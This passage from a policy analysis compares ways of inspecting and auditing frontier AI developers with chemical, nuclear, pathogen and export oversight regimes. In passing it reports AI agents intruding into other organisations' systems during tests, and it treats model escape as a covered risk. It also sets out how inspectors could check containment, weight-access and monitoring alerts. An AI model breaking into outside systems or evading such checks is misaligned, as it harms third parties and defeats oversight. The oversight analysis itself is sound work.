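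The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It selects them through an open call or from its scientific panel, and it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. The developer can't choose the experts, but it can object to any of them.

If the evaluation shows that the monitoring is poor, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

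Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, but its own staff see a version without other firms' secrets. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests that the company has broken the law.

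A company that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover. Refusing to answer therefore doesn't lower the maximum fine, and the Commission could still restrict the company's model.

### The first European requests

Published accounts of the August requests differ on some details. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". His date is probably more reliable, because his firm dealt with the AI Office on behalf of AI providers in Europe.

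The word "request" in Article 91's title could cause an argument over whether developers must answer. When the AI Office sends a "simple request" about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, the company doesn't have to answer, though it mustn't mislead officials if it does. Article 91 has no such exception for models and says that the provider "shall supply" the information. A developer that relied on the title to stay silent would be taking a considerable risk.

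According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP report in The New Indian Express, instead gives a total of just over 30 requests on all subjects.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, says the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions concerned security, external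 evaluation and monitoring. The August safety requests covered the same subjects, so she was probably describing those letters. None of these accounts reports a model evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

The AI Office employs about 125 people, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says is far too few. The Office also depends on the cooperation of the American government. After the American export-control orders, the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. These won't help if a developer can't legally send the Commission its model.

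### Does the European law cover a test that goes wrong?

Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, where a growing number of incidents begin. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

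The Commission says it won't apply the rules to a test, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who gives Hugging Face as an example. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but its developer could argue that it never meant to conduct a real-world test.

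OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so the AI Office can ask how they secure and monitor those models whether or not the Act covers unreleased ones. But to fine OpenAI for the July attack itself, the Office would probably have to show that the Act covered an unreleased model.

### Entering the building

The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 let AI Office officials inspect companies on site. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, they can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help them, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary.

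This power covers AI systems rather than the models behind them. It applies to systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and to systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including some high-risk systems and systems for law enforcement. An inspection of a chatbot might still reveal a good deal about its model. But most frontier training takes place in the United States, where European officials have no right to enter premises.

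Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science ministry can demand documents from a company or send officials to its offices to examine its records if the ministry finds or suspects a violation. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. A fine that small would not influence a frontier developer, although a public finding against the company might.

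### Who chooses the auditor

American proposals rely more on private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of check. The first would require every large developer to hire an outside firm each year to determine whether the developer had followed its own frontier AI framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which would protect secrets but make it hard to compare one year's records with the last.

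A company with a weak framework could pass that audit as long as it followed the framework. Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would pass if the chance of disaster was 1% (an expected loss of $10 billion) and fail if it was 10% ($100 billion). Nobody can measure that chance well, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

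The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't have unwelcome findings softened before officials saw them. If an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report that. An under secretary of commerce could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's results.

The licence gives a verifier some reason to be strict. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence, so the pressure to be strict would have to come mainly from the threat of losing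 the licence.

That might not be enough in such a small market. If only five companies need verifiers, an organisation whose income comes equally from two of them would lose half of it if one left. A developer could also choose the most lenient licensed organisation without breaking any rule.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes outside evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each covered developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers. Registration can be a much weaker check than a licence, depending on what an evaluator must prove to register.

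According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord's external auditor would assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, so they may end up writing the rules their auditors apply. The law firm adds that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

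| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who approves the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU model evaluation | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (pending) | Developer | Developer | Nobody, though the bill sets conditions |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (pending) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer | Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft not public | Draft not public | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department |
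| White House Accord | Company | Company | Nobody |

Illinois and California also have audit laws. California's validation process can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does not by itself address a competent auditor's interest in being rehired by the company.

### What happens after an auditor finds a serious danger

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

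The order would take effect when the Secretary served it, and the developer could challenge it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

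A judge is a good safeguard against an administration that wants to punish a company it dislikes. But if a model were spreading through other companies' computers, preparing a court filing could take up the most critical hours for containing it. The FRONTIER Act's short order and quick hearing seem better for that case, provided a court can lift a bad order within days.

Both proposals would also narrow the government's other options. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the export-control letter that took Fable offline, although officials could have cited other national security grounds.

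### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement.

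The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 plants in their sample in the treatment group. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

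Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors often reported readings just below the limit, which suggests that they invented numbers to fit it. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. The regulator tended to save severe penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report was riskiest for those plants.

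The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has the same incentive to report falsely as an auditor in Gujarat, and a false report would again mostly harm outsiders. Three differences make it unwise to expect effects of the same size.

A technician can repeat a smoke reading within days and compare it with a legal limit, but many judgements about AI have no such limit, and a second auditor who disagrees with the first may be no more correct. The method would work best for things that can be counted, such as the share of training-code changes that a person reviewed or the number of unopened alerts.

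There are also far fewer companies. Random assignment breaks up cosy relationships when there are hundreds of plants and many auditors. But with about five very large developers and perhaps four qualified auditors, each auditor would soon know every company, and some might have to withdraw because their staff used to work for one of the developers. Many experts have such ties. For example, an adviser on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has since joined OpenAI.

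Finally, the experiment tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it shows that the package worked but not how much each reform contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller effect. The FRONTIER Act's clause on reproducing a verifier's findings resembles the repeat measurements, but officials would use it only when they thought it necessary. Random checks would be better, because a verifier could then never rule out having its work repeated.

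### People who stay on site

An auditor who visits a company once or twice a year sees what it has kept, but someone who works there all year can see a decision while managers are still making it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded outside evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

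These are promises, so each company can decide what the evaluators see, who they report to and when they must leave. The two dates that the Accord's signatories agreed with White House officials in December concern an external auditor and a board committee, not embedded evaluators.

METR's study of internal models and its attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems give some idea of what evaluators could do. An evaluator with that access all year could check whether the company fixed the weaknesses and whether the next model had new ones.

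Who evaluators report to matters at least as much as what they can access. If they report only to the company's managers, they are useful advisers, but officials learn nothing from them. If they may publish only text the company has approved, readers can't tell what the company removed. An evaluator with the right to report a serious danger directly to a regulator, without permission, would be much closer to an inspector.

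The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used inspectors of this kind since the late 1970s. It normally stations at least two government employees as inspectors at each nuclear plant. The plant must give them private office space and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, sit in on meetings, watch tests and read the operators' logs.

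Inspectors who work beside the same managers for years may start to see problems as the managers do. The nuclear commission therefore limits an inspector to about seven years at one site. A frontier developer's methods can change completely in a much shorter time, so two or three years might suit AI better. A new inspector needs months to learn how the company's systems fit together, but replacing half the team at a time would keep some of that knowledge. Inspectors would also need a waiting period before they could work for a company they had inspected, since developers pay far more than governments do.

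Even resident inspectors can miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The acid had leaked for years while inspectors worked at the site. There had been signs of a leak, and the company had given the regulator false assurances about its own inspections of the lid. An embedded evaluator could make the same mistake by accepting a developer's summary of its logs without reading any of them.

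### An inspection, item by item

An inspection team might consist of two officials and a technical expert, with the right to see whatever they choose at a developer that has 50,000 chips. They would aim to compare what the company reported with what its systems recorded.

Inspectors could start with the run logs. A company with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available over a 90-day quarter (50,000 × 24 × 90). If it can account for only 98 million, the other 10 million may have been lost to repairs or idle time. But at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, those hours are also enough for 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A gap of less than a tenth could therefore hide a whole training run, so inspectors should ask for the job records for those hours.

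Next they would check access to the weights by comparing the list of accounts that can read the files with the current staff list, looking for people who have left or changed jobs. A trillion parameters stored in two bytes each fill two terabytes, which someone with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in about four and a half hours. A company that reviews unusual transfers only the next morning would discover the copying too late to stop it.

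Inspectors could use the monitoring alerts to check whether anyone responds when a model misbehaves. They could pick 50 alerts at random and measure how long it took a person to open each one and how long the model kept running. They could also have the company plant a harmless false alert without telling the staff on duty. Such a check might have given warning of the slow response that California alleges occurred at OpenAI in September.

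A random sample could also show whether the company had classified its incidents honestly. Suppose it recorded 40,000 blocked attempts to get around a restriction, but 200 of them (0.5%) had succeeded. The chance that a sample of 600 would include at least one of those 200 is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%. If only ten had succeeded, the chance would fall to about 14%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting habitual misreporting, but inspectors looking for a single hidden incident need a tip or a pattern such as network traffic at an odd hour.

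To check that a test environment is contained, the expert would run a small, harmless program inside it that tries to reach the internet. The program should also try indirect routes, such as the service that looks up website addresses, the store of software packages, and any machine that the test shares with other projects. A diagram showing a sealed network proves little, because someone may have opened a connection for an earlier test and forgotten to close it.

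The inspectors would finish by interviewing staff without managers in the room. They could ask the engineer on night duty who is allowed to stop a training run and whether anyone has ever done it. If the framework gives the night engineer that power but she says she would have to wake a vice-president, the inspectors have found a discrepancy that logs would not show. Employees can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them personally, but an American company cannot withhold its records on that ground.

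International inspectors at chemical and nuclear sites can check such things without taking trade secrets, and some of their methods could work for inspecting AI developers.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with him. But the court made such warrants fairly easy to get, since the agency needn't suspect a particular violation if it chose the business under a neutral plan. A law could therefore require yearly inspections of every large developer, with a judge approving each one.

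Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection against searches without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a vehicle junkyard without one. It held that such searches must serve a substantial government interest, that doing them without a warrant must be necessary, and that rules must limit the inspectors' discretion as a warrant would. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and said it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

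A government would have trouble getting frontier AI added to that list soon, because most of the rules for it are less than two years old. The government's best argument comes from *Patel*, where the court noted that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. If it had evidence of serious AI incidents, the government could argue that training frontier models does pose such a risk.

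Demands for documents are easier to defend. A subpoena must be within the agency's authority, relevant and not unreasonably broad. The company must also have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing. In the meantime, officials who fear that someone will delete logs can seek an order to preserve them.

Using private auditors wouldn't necessarily avoid these limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches because federal rules had required or strongly encouraged them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused to show its records to a verifier could owe up to $1 million a day. If penalties accumulated while the developer waited for a court to hear its objection, it could reasonably complain that it never had a real chance to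 object.

Inspectors also need no warrant if the company consents. Nuclear operators accept inspections as a condition of their licences, and an AI developer can voluntarily invite an evaluator to work inside the company. But the developer can withdraw a voluntary invitation, perhaps just when the evaluator has found something. In an emergency, such as a model attacking a hospital's network, officials could probably enter without a warrant, but only to deal with the emergency. They would need separate authority to search the rest of the company's records.

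## How dual-use technologies are overseen

Dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. Established regimes oversee four kinds of it: chemicals, nuclear material, pathogens and controlled exports. For each, governments have had to decide what companies declare, who checks it, how sites protect confidential information and how to penalize breaches. They were inspecting dangerous factories and laboratories for decades before anyone trained a frontier model, so these regimes have long records, which the AI laws don't have yet.

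### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 member states. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, in a quantity that fits that purpose. Inspectors can't observe someone's purpose, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as mustard gas. They have very few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them and that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year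 of unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared, since some of them could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. The threshold is 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Companies declare their past year's activity to their own government, along with their plans for the next year for listed chemicals. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The British authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 of them declared large-scale production of unlisted chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 activities, and none declared Schedule 3 activities.

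The OPCW used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year worldwide. It cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 for 2025, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted chemicals. Inspections of those plants last at most a day, and the plants get five days' notice. Between 2016 and 2025, inspectors made 40 such visits in Britain, or about one every 19 years for each declaring organisation. Organisations that declared Schedule 2 chemicals were inspected about once every ten years.

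Managed access rules let inspectors verify a declaration while the site protects its trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the methods for a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The site may cover equipment, log off computers, clear papers from desks and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If the site refuses access to something, its government must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

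Random selection can work well even when inspectors cannot enter most buildings. Suppose a site has 60 buildings, three of which contain something undeclared. If inspectors enter 12 at random, they have about a 49% chance of entering at least one of the three. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute.

In the United States, a 1998 law applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which later proposed the reporting rule for AI training runs, collects companies' declarations. Its officials accompany the international inspectors and help the company protect its secrets. If the company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. Samples can't leave the country for analysis, and a company can seek damages from the US government if an inspector's conduct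 costs it trade secrets. The penalties are small for a large company. The law originally set them at up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection and $5,000 for a record-keeping violation.

By August 2015, the OPCW had completed 3,000 industrial inspections, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero writes that Britain's inspections in 2025 left no unresolved issues. The serious violations have come from governments. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but left part of its chemical weapons programme out of its declaration. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. The treaty's schedules didn't list Novichok agents until 2020. Routine inspections of commercial plants were unlikely to reveal either programme.

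### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its main method is bookkeeping. Operators measure what enters and leaves each part of a plant, take a full inventory about once a year, and report the figures through their government. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and then look at what is missing:

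material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 517 kg, it has 3 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such figures with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

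Measurement errors limit this method at large plants. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles 8,000 kg a year, and the standard error of its yearly balance is 1%, or 80 kg. A loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities), for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent inventories.

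In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency had about 275 inspectors, according to an older IAEA brochure.

The design of the centrifuges at enrichment plants is a trade secret and could help another country build a bomb, so it would be dangerous for inspectors to learn too much. Under an arrangement from the early 1980s, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, but follow an agreed route. They can check, without studying the centrifuges, that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium.

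The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspection system failed in Iraq because it mostly checked what the government had declared. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. But Iraq was developing equipment to enrich uranium with electromagnets in other buildings at Tuwaitha and installing it in a large undeclared plant at Tarmiya. The IAEA had no routine right to enter those buildings. It discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the country. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the enrichment equipment away.

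The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, largely in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A country that accepts it must declare more than its nuclear material. It must also declare related research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to look for traces of enriched uranium.

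The IAEA's Additional Protocol is optional, and the agency can conclude much less about countries that haven't accepted it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s the IAEA found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries and was still looking for undeclared activity in 60 others. In 45 countries with a full safeguards agreement but no protocol, it could confirm only that declared material was in peaceful use.

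Even when the IAEA detects a violation, it can't impose a fine. It can report the country to the Security Council, which may do little. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Pathogens and the people who handle them

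In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. He used a false letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory. No law barred him from acquiring the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules back to this case. (Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC, and co-chaired the committee that drafted the first framework, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.)

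The first rules, from 1997, required laboratories to register only if they sent or received certain pathogens. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of all laboratories that held the strain in the letters. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had only kept its samples didn't have to register. Congress closed this gap in 2002, and a laboratory must now register to hold a "select agent", meaning a listed pathogen or toxin.

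The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that work with dangerous biological agents and toxins. An applicant must declare its rooms, the agents and toxins it will hold, its planned work and everyone who will have access. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years. The laboratory must also ask permission before changing its work. The program approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024.

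The FBI searches its records for anyone barred from access, such as people under indictment for serious crimes. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance, and the programme had refused 18 that year. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus, must also have three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and must keep assessing whether their staff are suitable. Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered at the end of the year. The government keeps the list of registered sites secret, which mainly protects them from theft and does less to keep their research from competitors.

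A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose part or all of its registration and must then stop work on the agents affected. Officials can instead let it follow a corrective action plan and send progress reports, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains. The Federation of American Scientists describes two cases involving restricted experiments that led to civil penalties of $40,000 to $1 million. A person who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful justification can be imprisoned for ten years. In 2024, officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations but referred 14 matters to the FBI.

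The record on theft looks very good, but a laboratory might never notice a theft, because a thief could take a few cells and grow more. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratories recovered the agent in the ninth case. Laboratories also reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, according to Henkel and colleagues' review of the reports, which Morse cites. Investigators confirmed one loss in that period, during a shipment.

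Inspections have also missed safety failures. In 2007 the CDC suspended all select agent work at Texas A&M University after an outside watchdog discovered the university hadn't reported a worker's infection. For about a decade, an Army laboratory in Utah sent out live anthrax it believed was dead, until a company in Maryland grew some in 2015.

Regulating biological agents by list has limits. Someone with microbiological training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature. According to the legal article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the list also covers only whole genomes, not shorter dangerous sequences.

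### What the rules did to research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tested whether the new laws had held back research. They compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. For a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that wasn't on the list. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the average number of papers for every million dollars of federal funding:

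| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Because the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, the increases specific to the regulated agents are smaller, about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

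The laws didn't drive researchers out of the field as a whole. The number of papers per year rose, new authors arrived and more institutions took part, although authors also left at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign researchers grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. That would be a surprising effect of the rules, which mainly restrict possession of the live organism.

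The method can't show how much of the extra cost came from the rules. Dias and colleagues couldn't match funding to particular papers. Morse adds that the study didn't account for the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities were also asking researchers to pay more of their own salaries from grants.

The sudden increase in funding may matter more than any of these. Annual biodefence funding at the main federal institute for infectious diseases rose from about $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion from 2004. If a million dollars always produced 17 anthrax papers three years later, an eightfold rise in funding in one year would cut that year's figure to about two papers per million, without any new rule. Averaging over several years would reduce this effect, but the control can't remove it, because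 *Klebsiella* researchers had no comparable increase in funding. Some of the new money also went to developing vaccines and drugs, which may produce few papers.

Researchers' accounts show that the rules imposed at least some of the burden. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes an Army virologist who got access to the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter the next level down, though the Army's own rules required some of these checks. Researchers also complained of having to record the exact volume of every sample, even when moving it within a laboratory. Yet in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the agents should be regulated.

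The study therefore makes a real slowdown plausible, especially for anthrax, but its fivefold figure is a poor estimate of the cost of regulation. It also doesn't measure the benefits, since a count of papers wouldn't show whether the rules had prevented an anthrax attack.

### Exports, and the retreat on encryption

Export controls apply when a product, or the knowledge of how to make it, goes to a foreign country or person. An American exporter first looks up its product on a published control list. Whether the product needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who is buying it and how it will be used. If it needs one, the exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who the buyer is and what the product is for, and other departments can review the application. This information is confidential by law.

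Officials sometimes visit the buyer before they issue an export licence, or afterwards to see whether the product is where it should be. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes roughly a thousand of these end-use checks a year but receives tens of thousands of licence applications, so it mostly relies on paperwork. The checks also need the foreign government's cooperation. Under a 2022 policy, BIS can put a company on a warning list if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and can restrict its purchases further after another 60.

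The civil penalty for a breach can reach twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can bar a company from exporting. In 2023 the manufacturer Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences.

Encryption is an example of a dual-use technology that consists of information. Until 1996, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, so Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in the US and a version with weaker encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student in California found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations.

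By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit keys from companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover them. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same workstations would have needed about 26 years to break a 56-bit key. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a special machine that broke one in 56 hours.

The limit on encryption exports was failing in other ways too. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and online shops and banks needed it. Phil Zimmermann published the source code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and people abroad scanned the pages. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

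In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review, though they had to report sales of many products afterwards. People who published encryption source code only had to tell officials its web address. Later changes let companies classify most ordinary products themselves and send in a yearly list. Officials had largely given up on stopping the technology from spreading, but they still found out what companies were selling.

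### The four regimes beside frontier AI

| | What is declared | Who checks | Protection of secrets | Cost of a breach | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals | Listed chemicals, large-scale production, plans | OPCW, with national escorts | Managed access; secrecy agreements for inspectors | Modest US fines; sanctions on states | Few problems in industry; hidden state programmes |
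| Nuclear material | Stocks and movements by weight | IAEA | Agreed routes and managed access | Referral to the Security Council | Missed Iraq before 1991; caught North Korea |
| Pathogens (US) | Agents, rooms, staff and planned work | CDC and Department of Agriculture; FBI for staff | Secret list of sites | Suspension, fines, prison | No reported thefts in the years above; some missed safety failures |
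| Exports (US) | Product, buyer and use | BIS and other departments | Confidential applications | Up to twice the transaction value; export bans | Retreated on encryption |
| Frontier AI | Frameworks, test summaries, incidents; in the EU, models above a compute threshold | Mostly the developer; the EU can demand documents and evaluate models | Redaction and confidential filing | $1 million per violation in California; 3% of turnover in the EU | Enforcement began in 2026 |

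AI developers already declare quite a lot, but the biggest gap in the last row is independent checking, which the other four regimes all have in some form.

### Where the comparison holds

Belfield wants an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and he bases much of his case on how concentrated AI chip production is. He points out that many steps in the process have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control. A treaty could use this as leverage by denying advanced chips to any country without an approved system for regulating frontier AI. Nuclear inspections depend on a similar bargain, in which countries accept them partly in return for civilian technology.

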